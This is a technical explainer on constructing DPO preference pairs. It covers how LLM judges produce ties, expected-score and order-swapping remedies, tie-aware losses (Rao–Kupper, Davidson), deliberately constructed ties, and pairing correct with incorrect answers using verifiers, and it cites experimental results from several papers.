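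*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared expected scores with most probable scores on two datasets of human preferences, RewardBench and MT-Bench. Across four judges and several forms of judging, the expected score was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. With pointwise scores from 1 to 9, using the expected score raised GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%, counting a tie as half right. Almost all of GPT-4o's gain comes from ties. Its most probable scores tied on 17% of pairs, and its expected scores ranked 72% of those correctly. Since ties had counted as 50% accuracy, this adds 0.17 × 22, or 3.7 points, to the overall accuracy.

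Asking for a finer scale helped less. Going from 9 to 99 levels cut Llama's tie rate from 35% to 24%, but GPT-4o's rose from 17% to 20%, perhaps because it gave the same few scores repeatedly, as GPT-5 did in Landesberg's tests.

Reasoning before scoring also made the expected score less useful. Once the judge has written an argument, its probabilities concentrate on the score the argument supports. When GPT-4o reasoned first, the spread of its pointwise scores fell by more than half. The accuracy of its expected scores dropped by only 0.6 points, but Llama's dropped from 79.3% to 72.7%.

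*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) combined expected scores with a 100-point scale. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the share of pairs on which scores and direct comparisons disagreed fell from 23.32% to 14.89%. Part of this fall comes simply from having fewer ties, because equal scores count as a disagreement whenever the direct comparison has a winner.

They also tested the effect on DPO, which few others have done. Choosing pairs by expected 100-point scores rather than written 5-point scores raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 19.13% to 20.52% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 16.82% to 18.54% for Qwen2.5-7B. With 805 questions, differences this small could easily be due to chance. The win rates without length control rose by more than 3 points each, which suggests that some of the improvement came from longer answers.

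Expected scores take no extra calls, but the developer needs the judge's token probabilities, which some hosted models don't provide.

### Judging more than once, and in both orders

Without those probabilities, a developer can sample several scores and average them. On Landesberg's 500-prompt subset, averaging five scores per response cut the share of prompts with a tie for the top score from 99% to 29%, but the accuracy of the choices rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Rescoring only the top two responses when their scores were close gave 51.0% accuracy, with 7.7 judge calls per prompt instead of 20.

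In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) compared averaging written scores with using expected scores. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored pairs of attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks, which an AI agent carries out on a command line. With one written score per attempt, 26.7% of pairs tied. Averaging 16 written scores reduced this to 5.5%. Expected scores never tied, and those from a single call were about as accurate as the average of 16 written scores. Averaging 16 expected scores raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. Averaging reduces random variation between calls, but not any bias they share.

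In pairwise judging, many judges favour a response because it appears first or second. The usual check is to judge each pair twice with the order swapped and call it a tie if the winner changes, but this brings back many ties. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) reports tie rates from about 24% to over 45% for judges comparing the relevance of search results. When a judge picked the same winner in both orders, it was right more than 85% of the time.

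Combining a judge's probabilities from both answer orders before picking a winner keeps more of the information. Suppose a judge gives A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first, and a 40% chance when B does. The two verdicts conflict, but the average favours A, at 65%. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that merging the two orders before deciding, rather than after, raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%. In *TrustJudge*, the same idea reduced the share of five-response sets in which Llama-3.1-70B's verdicts contradicted each other, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, from 15.22% to 4.40%.

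Kwok and colleagues use fewer comparisons to balance the order across several candidates. They arrange the candidates in a random ring and compare only neighbours, so each candidate appears once in first position and once in second.

If the judge compares candidates repeatedly, we can fit the Bradley–Terry model to its verdicts to get one score per candidate, such that the predicted win rates best match the observed ones. Suppose the judge compares each pair among A, B and D ten times, five in each order. A beats D seven times, A beats B six times, and B beats D six times. With the average score set to zero, the fitted scores are 0.42 for A, 0 for B and −0.42 for D.

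The three-way tie is gone, and the wrong answer now ranks last. But the gap between A and D is only 0.84, with a standard error of about 0.55, so even after 30 comparisons there is a fair chance that this order is due to noise.

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, fitted scores like these to an LLM judge's comparisons of films, wines and other options on particular qualities. This consistently gave better ratings than asking the judge for a number directly. The judge could also call a difference negligible, which they coded as one half. But in the printed formula, one half multiplies the score difference by zero, so these verdicts don't affect the fit. Counting a tie as half a win for each side would instead pull the two scores together.

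### When a forced choice only labels noise

These methods can produce a winner for almost any pair. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), comparing the probabilities of the answers "A" and "B", or comparing two expected scores, left exact ties in only 0.15% of judgments. But if the two responses are equally good, chance or the judge's biases decide the winner, and DPO trains on that pair like any other.

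Forced choices also hide how often a judge sees no difference between two answers, as *BayesJudge* (2026) shows formally. One judge might find A better 60% of the time and B better 40%. Another might find A better 20% of the time and otherwise see no difference, so it flips a coin. Both will choose A 60% of the time, so we can't distinguish them by their labels.

Verdicts on closely matched answers can be unstable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two good responses to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. The responses averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 when scored separately. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts went against its own majority for that question, and on 28% of questions more than a fifth of the verdicts did. It took an average of 11 votes to match the 50-vote majority with 95% probability. Even a stable majority can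 reflect bias, since GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict favoured the first response shown on 72% of questions.

The judge's apparent confidence is not a reliable filter either. In one of Landesberg's tests, among pairs where the token probabilities gave A an average 98% chance of winning, A actually won only 61% of the time. Asking the judge to state a probability instead reduced the average error from 0.27 to 0.12.

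Kwok and colleagues give an example of what breaking ties can cost. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the same two attempts at a database task 100 times, one correct and one incorrect:

| Type of score | Correct attempt higher | Tie | Incorrect attempt higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written, 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected, 1 to 5 | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

The written scores rarely separated the attempts but were never wrong when they did. Expected scores on the same scale always separated them, but ranked the wrong attempt higher about three times in ten. With a single call per pair, using expected scores would therefore replace missing labels with some reversed ones. Averaging several calls should help in this case, because most of them score the correct attempt higher.

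Some judges have little finer information to extract. Other judges that Kim tested tied on as few as 6.4% of pairs of different tables, but their rankings had almost no correlation with true quality, or a negative one. Trained reward models rarely tie because they usually output a real number, but they can still be inaccurate. *IdeaReward* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four general-purpose reward models on pairs of research ideas, one from an accepted paper and one from a rejected paper. The models' accuracy ranged from 48.4% to 51.5%, about the same as the 50% expected from guessing.

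A developer can check for this by comparing the new winners in a sample of previously tied pairs with human labels or a verifier. Accuracy near 50% means the finer judgments have added only noise. If accuracy is higher overall but drops when the scores are close, a tolerance can help. *TrustJudge* lets the user declare a tie whenever two expected scores differ by less than a set amount, and recommends a small positive value. The developer still has to decide whether to drop the remaining ties or use them in training.

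## What should be done with pairs that stay tied?

Some candidates will tie however carefully the judge scores them, and what to do depends on where the tie falls. In the six-candidate example, A, B and D share the top score of 8. Best-against-worst pairing still works because F scored only 3, and the developer just has to choose one of the three as the winner. But in a pair such as A and B, the scores give no basis for choosing a winner. If every candidate for a prompt has the same score, every possible pair is tied.

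### Choosing among equal candidates

*LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) gives the full rule behind the Japanese models described earlier. A fixed-seed random draw picks one winner from the candidates tied at the top and up to two losers from those tied at the bottom, so one prompt can supply two pairs with the same winner.

Drawing one winner at random gives, on average, the same gradient as training on all the possible pairs with equal weight, so over thousands of prompts it loses little compared with keeping every pair. But neither approach removes mistakes such as preferring D to F.

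Considering length and similarity to the loser can help a developer choose between tied top candidates better than a random draw would. Suppose the loser has 400 tokens and the two top candidates have 500 and 700. Liu and colleagues limit the length ratio to 1.5, so the 500-token candidate passes and the 700-token one fails. Drawing at random and then checking the length would lose the prompt half the time, while drawing only from the candidates that pass would always keep it. Razin and colleagues found that a winner's probability falls most when the loser resembles it, which suggests choosing the top candidate least like the loser, though they did not test this as a way to break ties.

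If a verifier is available, it can break many ties by itself. *BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adjusts a reward model's scores on mathematics problems before ranking the candidates. It doubles positive scores for correct final answers and halves them for incorrect ones, and does the reverse for negative scores. If a correct and an incorrect candidate both scored 3, their adjusted scores would be 6 and 1.5 respectively.

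### When every candidate has the same score

Wan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in seven rounds of DPO, sampling up to 16 new candidates per prompt in each round. They left a prompt out of a round if all its candidates had the same score. They sampled again in the next round, so the prompt could return once the model's answers had changed.

Liu and colleagues need no separate rule for tied pairs because their minimum score gap already excludes these prompts. Their judge scores safety from 1 to 5, and the minimum gap is 1, so it excludes only exact ties. For helpfulness, the minimum gap is 2, which also excludes prompts where the scores differ only slightly.

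How much data this loses depends on the judge. Wan and colleagues' reward model outputs real numbers, so if 16 responses get identical scores, they are probably almost identical themselves, and the model could learn little from that prompt. A judge that gives whole numbers from 1 to 10 can tie four quite different responses. The lost prompts are mostly ones that the model handles about equally well every time, because they are either easy for it or far too hard, so they aren't a random sample. For these, finer scores or more samples might still produce a usable pair. Extra samples may not help, though, and the BEACON method instead stops sampling early when the scores vary little. Its models were about as accurate as models trained on pairs from a fixed 16 samples, and they needed fewer samples per prompt as training went on.

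### Dropping tied pairs

Most developers drop tied pairs. Chen and colleagues cite Llama 3, whose developers trained on pairs with a clearly better response and discarded pairs of similar ones. Developers can lose only a modest amount of data this way. About 17% of the pairs in UltraFeedback are near-ties, according to a paper at the 2025 NAACL conference. But GPT-5 gave equal scores to two-thirds of the pairs in Landesberg's tests, and with a judge like that, dropping ties would remove most of the possible pairs.

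Dropping tied pairs also discards evidence that their responses are about equally good. Chen and colleagues trained a model with DPO on clear pairs only, with β = 0.1, then measured its implicit reward margins on 3,980 held-out pairs of translations with nearly equal quality. The margins averaged 0.7 but had a standard deviation of 13.2. In Bradley–Terry terms, a margin of 13 means near certainty, so training had moved a lot of probability towards one translation in most of these pairs, in no consistent direction.

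### Naming a winner anyway

To use a tied pair in plain DPO, a developer has to call one response the winner. Suppose that labels for a pair name A the winner with probability γ and B with probability 1 − γ. With m as A's implicit reward margin over B, the expected loss is

−γ · log σ(m) − (1 − γ) · log σ(−m)

Its derivative with respect to m is σ(m) − γ, so the loss is lowest where σ(m) = γ, which means

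m = log(γ/(1 − γ))

If A wins 75% of the time, the ideal margin is log 3, or about 1.1. For a true tie, γ is one half and the ideal margin is zero. (The main text of Chen and colleagues' paper has an extra factor of β in this formula. It seems to be a misprint, because the margin already contains β and their appendix derives the result without it.)

A margin of zero means that training should change the probabilities of both responses by the same factor. If the reference policy makes response A ten times as probable as response B, the ideal model does too, even though the two are tied. Ties therefore keep the model near the reference policy.

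That is the ideal with many labels per pair, but a dataset usually has only one, so nothing in the pair itself stops the model from learning an arbitrary preference. Only other tied pairs can stop it, if they differ in similar ways and have opposite labels. The label also affects the model from the first update. If the two responses are alike, as tied responses often are, training on them can lower the probability of both, as it did with the pairs of refusals in Razin and colleagues' safety experiment.

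### Losses with a tie as a third outcome

Chen and colleagues replaced the Bradley–Terry model in DPO with two older models from statistics that allow ties. In the first, which Rao and Kupper published in 1967, a judge perceives the difference between two responses with some random error, and declares a winner only if the perceived difference exceeds a threshold α. With ν = e^α, the probabilities are

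A wins: σ(m − α)

B wins: σ(−m − α)

tie: (ν² − 1) · σ(m − α) · σ(−m − α)

The second model, which Davidson published in 1970, keeps a property of Bradley–Terry that the threshold breaks: A's chance of winning divided by B's is always e^m. Davidson also made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. The three outcomes then have probabilities in the ratio

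A wins : tie : B wins = e^(m/2) : 2ν : e^(−m/2)

In both models, ν controls how common ties are. Chen and colleagues assumed that two equally good responses tie half the time, which requires ν = 3 for Rao–Kupper (so α is about 1.1) and ν = 1 for Davidson, and they did not tune either value. A developer whose judge ties more often could raise ν. For equally good responses, the odds of a tie are (ν − 1)/2 in Rao–Kupper and ν in Davidson, so a tie rate of 80% would need ν = 9 or ν = 4, respectively.

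| Margin | Model | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Bradley–Terry | 0.50 | n/a | 0.50 |
| 0 | Rao–Kupper and Davidson | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | Bradley–Terry | 0.88 | n/a | 0.12 |
| 2 | Rao–Kupper | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 2 | Davidson | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.07 |

The training loss is the negative log probability of the recorded outcome. For a pair with a clear winner, Rao–Kupper gives −log σ(m − α), which is the DPO loss with a fixed offset, so the margin must be about 1.1 larger to reach the same loss as in standard DPO. For a tied pair, the loss under both models is lowest at a margin of zero and rises on either side. Rao–Kupper pulls the margin back towards zero more strongly, with a weight of 0.67 at a margin of 2, against 0.23 for Davidson.

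### The same result from ordinary DPO code

With ν = 1, the Davidson probabilities simplify to

A wins: σ(m/2)²

tie: 2 · σ(m/2) · σ(−m/2)

B wins: σ(−m/2)²

These are the probabilities for two independent Bradley–Terry votes, each with half the margin, where a split vote counts as a tie. Ties arise in a similar way when a judge compares each pair in both orders.

After taking logarithms, the loss is −2 log σ(m/2) for a clear pair and −log σ(m/2) − log σ(−m/2), plus a constant, for a tied pair. The margin m is proportional to β, so halving β halves m. A developer can therefore train with the Davidson loss without writing a new loss function, by halving β, entering each clear pair twice, and entering each tied pair once with A as the winner and once with B.

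Entering a tied pair twice, once in each order, also removes the arbitrary push toward one answer at the start of training. When the margin is zero, the two copies have equal and opposite gradients, which cancel. The pair has an effect only after other pairs have moved the margin, and then it pushes the margin back toward zero.

### Results in translation and summarisation

In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues sampled 32 English translations of each Chinese sentence from a 7-billion-parameter model and scored them with BLEURT, a learned metric that compares a translation with a human one. The best and worst translations formed the clear pair. The two non-identical translations with the closest scores formed the tied pair, and plain DPO treated the higher-scoring one as the winner. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind. They also measured KL divergence from the reference policy,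 which is zero if training has changed nothing and grows as the model's outputs drift.

Adding tied pairs to the clear ones lowered plain DPO's best BLEURT score from 67.1 to 66.6, against a starting score of 61.6. This excludes one run on clear pairs that scored higher by producing translations three times too long. Both tie-aware losses, Rao–Kupper and Davidson, reached 67.1 with the ties included, and with less drift. In the best case, the KL divergence was about 12 for Rao–Kupper and 13 for Davidson, compared with 29 for DPO on clear pairs.

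The tie-aware losses also change how β works, which makes runs with the same β hard to compare. The equivalence above fixes this for Davidson, because a Davidson run at β = 0.4 is a plain DPO run at β = 0.2 with the ties in both directions. Here are the runs matched in this way, with BLEURT first and KL divergence in brackets:

| β in plain DPO | Clear pairs only | Ties with one winner | Ties in both directions |
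|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 66.2 (68) | 66.6 (36) | 67.1 (17) |
| 0.3 | 66.4 (63) | 66.6 (26) | 66.9 (27) |
| 0.4 | 66.4 (56) | 66.6 (18) | 67.1 (13) |
| 0.5 | 66.5 (51) | 66.4 (15) | 67.0 (10) |

At these values of β, ties in both directions gave the best translations every time, usually with the least drift. They also scored best on COMET, a second translation metric, but ties with one winner scored below clear pairs alone on that metric. Clear pairs alone needed a much larger β, of 1.2 or more, to do as well as ties in both directions. So in this experiment, including the ties had much of the same effect as using a larger β.

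For summarisation, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on existing pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. These pairs had no tie labels, so they first ran DPO on the whole set and then treated the pair with the smallest margin for each prompt as tied. This marked about 14,000 pairs, or 15%. The measure was how often a reward model preferred the trained model's summary to a human-written one:

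| β in plain DPO | Clear pairs only | Ties with one winner | Ties in both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 67.9% | 63.7% | 64.8% |
| 0.05 | 70.3% | 63.3% | 71.5% |
| 0.1 | 62.5% | 57.4% | 66.0% |

Picking a winner for tied pairs lowered the win rate by 4 to 7 points each time, and including each tied pair in both orders recovered some or all of the loss. With 256 test summaries, each win rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so the consistent direction is better evidence than any single difference. These results don't show that adding ties gives better task performance than dropping them, but the tie-aware losses did well at low drift from the reference model. At a KL divergence of about 12, both of these losses won about 68% of comparisons, while plain DPO on clear pairs won 64% at 10.

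Chen and colleagues also reversed the winner and loser in every tied summary pair. The win rate was 60.9% with the reversed labels and 58.6% with the original ones, so the labels carried little or no useful information. This result supports their method of finding ties and shows that forcing a winner can add little when two responses really are close.

Results differed for French-to-English translation, which had only about 800 pairs of each kind. All the methods had nearly the same BLEURT score, between 76.4 and 76.6. But on BLEU, an older metric based on matching words and phrases, plain DPO scored 38.9 with clear pairs and 39.1 with ties added, while Davidson scored 37.8 and Rao–Kupper only 36.1. Many of the Rao–Kupper models wrote translations that were too long, by more than half in the worst case. Keeping a model near the reference policy evidently doesn't stop it from exploiting the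 metric used to choose the pairs.

It is hard to tell why ties hurt plain DPO here, because the closest two of 32 translations may often be near-copies. Some of the harm could come from that similarity rather than from an arbitrary label. Chen and colleagues also did not report Rao–Kupper runs on clear pairs alone, so the offset and the ties could each explain some of that method's results.

*TODO* (ICLR 2025) uses a similar loss, with a threshold below which the judge declares a tie. Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B predicted held-out preferences better when trained with this loss than with DPO. The loss also did well on data without ties, where it is just DPO with a fixed offset. At least part of the benefit of tie-aware losses may therefore not come from how they handle ties.

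### Ties added on purpose

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) builds ties deliberately, rather than taking them from the judging process, to stop a model from learning unintended preferences. If winners in a dataset tend to be longer than losers, DPO can lower its loss by favouring length, even if length has nothing to do with quality. More data with the same pattern won't help, but a pair of equally good responses that differ only in length does, since the model can fit it only if length doesn't affect its preference.

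Moya and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which the reward is a weighted sum of features, some relevant to quality and some not. Let d be the difference between two tied responses in the irrelevant features. Averaging the DPO loss over both directions, as in the Davidson loss but with the full margin, gives the gradient

(β/2) · tanh(m/2) · d

for the weights on the irrelevant features, and zero for the weights on the relevant ones. The factor tanh(m/2) is 0 at a margin of 0, 0.46 at a margin of 1 and 0.96 at a margin of 4. A tie therefore has no effect if the model is already indifferent between the responses, and an increasing effect the more it prefers one of them.

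This suggests a way to choose ties when there are too many to train on. The first step is to train a model with DPO on the ordinary pairs, compute its margin on every available tie, and keep the ties with the largest absolute margins. The second is to train again from the original starting point on the ordinary pairs plus the selected ties, with one winner picked at random for each tie. A single label works here because all the ties differ in the same few features, so the arbitrary labels cancel across the dataset. In Chen and colleagues' translation data, each tied pair may differ in its own way, so the labels would cancel much less.

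The margin doesn't fully determine how much a tie helps. When irrelevant features are correlated, reducing the model's reliance on one can increase its reliance on another, so some ties do harm. Moya and colleagues derive a more exact measure that accounts for this, but it needs gradients and an estimate of the loss function's curvature. They prove that selecting by absolute margin gives the largest expected improvement among rules that use only margins. The proof assumes that the differences between tied responses are normally distributed, with the same pattern of correlations as in the training data, and that the ties have only a small total weight.

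They tested the rule on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with two artificial tasks. In one, the model recommended one of two hotels. The better hotel depended mainly on price, distance and star rating, while seven other fields, such as the building's age, correlated positively with quality in training and negatively in testing. To make a tie, they replaced those seven fields in the better hotel's profile with another hotel's values. In the other task, the safer of two responses always won, and it usually contained more emojis in training and fewer in testing. They made a tie by removing the emojis from the safe response.

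With 500 ties, choosing by margin gave 92.1% accuracy on the hotel test and choosing at random gave 74.6%. On the emoji test, the accuracies were 68.4% and 59.3%, respectively. Random selection did not reach the same accuracy even with 750 ties. The more exact measure did about as well as the margin on hotels and worse on emojis, so the margin, which takes less computation, seems good enough. Its advantage over random selection shrank as the selection grew towards the whole set of ties, because the two methods were then choosing mostly the same ties.

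These gains are large, but they come from tasks where the irrelevant features were known and easy to change. Moya and colleagues leave open how to build reliable ties from ordinary data and how many to use. Changing a response's length or tone without changing its quality is harder than deleting emojis. Because the ideal margin is zero, tie training also removes only preferences that DPO has added, so a model that favoured long answers before DPO will still favour them afterwards.

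### Which ties are worth keeping

The constructed ties were equal by design, but a judge may give the same score to answers that differ in quality, as it does with A and D. Training on that pair as a tie would teach the model not to prefer the correct answer.

Mistaking a real difference for a tie is less harmful than naming the wrong winner, because it weakens a preference without reversing it. On one of Kim's datasets, the judge tied 42% of the pairs that had a real difference in quality. If it ranked all the others correctly and a developer entered the ties in both directions, the better response would win 79% of the time, which gives an ideal margin of 1.3. The model would still learn to prefer that response, but only moderately.

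Whether to break a tie depends on how accurate a forced choice would be. When Landesberg made GPT-5 break its own ties, it was right 78.5% of the time. Labels with that accuracy have an ideal margin of 1.3, and treating the pairs as ties would erase that useful preference. If the forced choice were right only 55% of the time, the ideal margin would be 0.2, and a developer would lose almost nothing by treating the pair as a tie.

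Dropping ties that survive such a check is a reasonable default. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, dropping them led to little or no loss in task performance, and a larger β can limit drift without them. Keeping ties makes more sense when drift is a problem or when the two responses differ in something the model should ignore. If A and B are equally correct but B is twice as long, including the pair twice, with each response preferred once, works against a preference for length that the model may be learning from other pairs.

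Selecting by absolute margin is risky when the ties come from a judge. A large margin reveals an unwanted preference if the tie was constructed, but if a judge scored the answers equally, it may also reflect a real difference that the scores didn't capture. For example, a model that has learned some arithmetic could have a large margin in favour of A over D and a small one between A and B. The rule would then select A and D, and training would undo the model's correct preference for A.

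## How should answers be paired when some are correct and some are not?

When a verifier can check the final answers to a mixed prompt, its results can conflict with the judge's scores. In the six-candidate example, the judge scored D, which is wrong, above C, which is correct.

Ranking by the judge's score alone ignores the verifier and lets D win three pairs. The alternative is to rank correct answers above incorrect ones and use the score only to order candidates within each group. This puts A and B first, followed by C, D, E and F. Pairing each correct answer with each incorrect one gives nine pairs. The judge's scores agree with six of these, tie on two (A over D and B over D) and reverse one (C over D), so the verifier adds information only in the three pairs where D loses.

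If the developer also makes pairs within each group, only A and B remain tied. D then beats E and F but loses to A, B and C.

Even when correctness comes first, the developer still has to choose which wrong answer should be the loser. Pairing the best correct answer with the lowest-scoring wrong one gives A or B over F, which the judge's scores would have allowed anyway. To teach the model that D is wrong, the developer has to pick losers at random or choose the highest-scoring wrong answer. But a convincing wrong answer may closely resemble a correct one, which raises the risk that training also lowers the winner's probability.

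A weighted sum adds a bonus for correctness to the judge's score. In the example, C overtakes D only if the bonus is more than 2. On a scale from 1 to 10, any bonus above 9 gives the same order as sorting by correctness first. With a smaller bonus, an incorrect answer can outrank a correct one if the gap in their judge scores is large enough. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a sum of this kind as a reward for reinforcement learning. An answer gets 1 for being correct and 0.2 for a valid format, and loses up to 0.5 for excessive length. A correct answer therefore gets at least 0.5 and an incorrect one at most 0.2, so correct answers always get the higher reward.

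The size of the bonus also affects which pairs meet a minimum score gap. With a bonus of 3, A leads D by 3 points but C leads D by 1, so a minimum gap of 2 would drop the pair that prefers C to D. Multiplying the scores, as BEACON does, is less predictable. Its rule turns a correct answer's score of −1 into −0.5 and an incorrect answer's score of 1 into 0.5, so the incorrect answer still ranks higher. Ranking by correctness first is simpler and has no weight to tune, so it makes sense unless the developer has a reason to let the judge's score override the verifier's result.

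### Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization

An influential early method for mixed prompts checks final answers against known ones instead of using a judge. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) sampled many step-by-step solutions to each problem from Llama-2-70B-Chat and split them into a correct list and an incorrect list. They went down both lists together to make a fixed number of pairs, restarting a list whenever it ran out, and skipped the problem if either list was empty. After training, they sampled new solutions from the updated model and repeated the process, using the previous round's model as the reference policy.

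The GSM8K experiment sampled 30 solutions and made 10 pairs per problem, which gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round. It also added the dataset's human-written solution to each problem's list of correct answers, so that problems the model never solved could still supply pairs.

Their loss adds a likelihood term for the winner to the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(m) − α · log π(w)/|w|

Here |w| is the winner's length in tokens, and they set α to 1. The DPO part raises the winner's log-probability with a weight of β · σ(−m), and the new term adds a weight of α/|w|. With their β of 0.1 and a winner of 100 tokens, these weights start at 0.05 and 0.01. When the margin m reaches 3, the DPO weight has fallen to about 0.005, while the new term's weight is still 0.01. The new term therefore matters most late in training, when the DPO part has little effect on the pair.

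The table gives test accuracy on GSM8K, on ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions) and on MATH (competition problems):

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| Fine-tuning on the winners | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| Plain DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| DPO with likelihood term, round 1 | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |
| Round 2 | 78.0% | 86.2% | 19.9% |
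| Round 3 | 81.1% | 86.7% | 20.8% |

On GSM8K, the likelihood term added 11 points in the first round. Fine-tuning on the winners before plain DPO was not an adequate substitute, with accuracy of 60.3%. The changes in log-probability may explain why. Plain DPO lowered the winners' log-probability, the likelihood displacement described earlier, while the added term raised it. Fine-tuning on the winners alone raised the losers' log-probability almost as much as the winners', so training needed the losers too.

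Sampling again from the updated model also helped more than making extra pairs. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round raised GSM8K accuracy from 73.1% to 74.8%, while a second round raised it to 78.0%. The gains shrank as later rounds reused the same problems, and a fourth round added only 0.5 points.

Later teams have kept parts of this method, with less consistent results. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the report on the Ling models, describes a DPO stage with the same kind of likelihood term, on pairs chosen with a judge and a reward model. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, apply the term only when the winner's probability has fallen below its value under the reference policy. For their 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, removing the term lowered scores on GSM8K and MATH by only 0.2 to 0.5 points. The effect may have been small because they gave the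 term a weight of just 0.05 and their models started out much stronger than Llama 2.

More rounds of DPO can also lower accuracy. *Timo* (2024), on reasoning about dates and times, reports that accuracy on its maths-related tasks fell from 63.9% after one round to 62.1% after two and 57.8% after three. A developer should therefore test the model on held-out problems before starting another round.

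### How many pairs should one prompt supply?

A prompt with k correct answers among n candidates yields k(n − k) pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. With 16 candidates, that is 64 pairs when eight are correct but only 15 when one is. If every pair is used, most of the training pairs come from prompts of medium difficulty. When the model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the expected number of pairs is n(n − 1)p(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.5.

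Taking a fixed number of pairs from every mixed prompt, as Pang and colleagues did, evens this out. For 16 candidates, the averages are:

| Chance of solving the problem | Chance that the prompt is mixed | All pairs | Ten pairs per mixed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 15% | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 10% or 90% | 81% | 21.6 | 8.1 |
| 30% or 70% | 99.7% | 50.4 | 10.0 |
| 50% | 100% | 60.0 | 10.0 |

If every correct answer is paired with every incorrect one, a problem that the model solves half the time gets 25 times as many pairs as one it solves 1% of the time. Using ten pairs for each prompt that has both correct and incorrect answers reduces the ratio to about 7.

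Within a prompt, each answer of the rarer kind, correct or incorrect, has more influence on training. If k of n answers are correct and all pairs are used, each correct answer is pushed up n − k times and each incorrect answer is pushed down k times, with every pair weighted equally at the start of training. If only one of 16 answers is correct, it wins 15 pairs while each wrong answer loses one. This is useful if the correct answer uses a method the model rarely produces, but if the answer was correct by luck, all 15 pairs favour a bad method.

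Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Q-Reflector*, use a tighter cap. Their model is given screenshots from before and after a phone agent's action and returns a yes-or-no verdict on whether the action worked and helped with the task. They sampled five responses per input and removed any that were malformed, truncated or duplicated. For each input, they kept at most the first two responses with the wrong verdict and paired each with a correct one. This gave 559 pairs from 880 inputs, so at least 321 inputs produced no pairs.

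Sampling more answers would turn some of those inputs into mixed prompts, but these may not be worth adding. Xu and colleagues normally sampled five solutions to each of about 9,000 mathematics problems. When they sampled more, more of the problems had both correct and incorrect solutions, but the trained versions of Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both did worse.

Their explanation is that the extra problems are ones the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time has a 5% chance of giving a mixed prompt with five samples and a 47% chance with 64. The one correct solution may then be a fluke. Similarly, when the model nearly always succeeds, the one wrong solution may be a slip that is weak evidence of what the model needs to learn. If the number of epochs stayed the same, the larger datasets also meant more training steps, so overtraining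 could explain part of the drop.

According to *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025), many teams remove very easy and very hard prompts from reasoning data, usually only once, before training starts. Filtering done once goes out of date as the model improves. On the ARC questions, Pang and colleagues got about 20,000 pairs in the first round, 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third, because the model was giving fewer wrong answers. They had already raised the sampling temperature for the third round to make the model's answers more varied, hoping to get more mistakes.

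### Does the winner have to be correct?

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much the correctness labels matter. They sampled answers from Nemotron-4B and used the same 3,500 mathematics problems to build four sets of pairs, one for each combination of a correct or incorrect winner with a correct or incorrect loser. They then trained Nemotron-8B on each set with DPO. Nemotron-8B scored about 71.1% on mathematics before this training.

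| Winner over loser | Mathematics | STEM |
|---|---|---|
| Correct over incorrect | 73.0% | 57.26% |
| Correct over correct | between 71.9% and 73.0% | 56.72% |
| Incorrect over incorrect | 71.9% | 57.09% |
| Incorrect over correct | between 71.9% and 73.0% | 56.63% |

All four sets improved the mathematics score, even the one in which the preferred answer was always wrong. The usual choice, preferring correct answers to incorrect ones, did best, but it scored only 1.1 points higher than the worst.

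Training on pairs that prefer an incorrect answer to a correct one still improved the model by at least 0.8 points, compared with 1.9 for the normal pairs. This is the most surprising result, because swapping the winner and loser of a pair exactly reverses its gradient at the first update. If correctness were responsible for the gain, the swapped pairs should have made the model worse by about as much as the normal pairs improved it. If the two sets contain the same responses, a rough estimate is that at most 0.55 points of the normal pairs' gain came from the labels and at least 1.35 from something that doesn't depend on them.

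Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the learning signal lies in the quality of the reasoning rather than in the final answer. That can explain why pairs with two correct or two incorrect answers help. It doesn't easily explain the result for the swapped pairs, unless the wrong answers were often better reasoned than the correct ones. Part of the gain may come from selecting the best-performing checkpoint from each training run, which favours any trained model over the untrained one.

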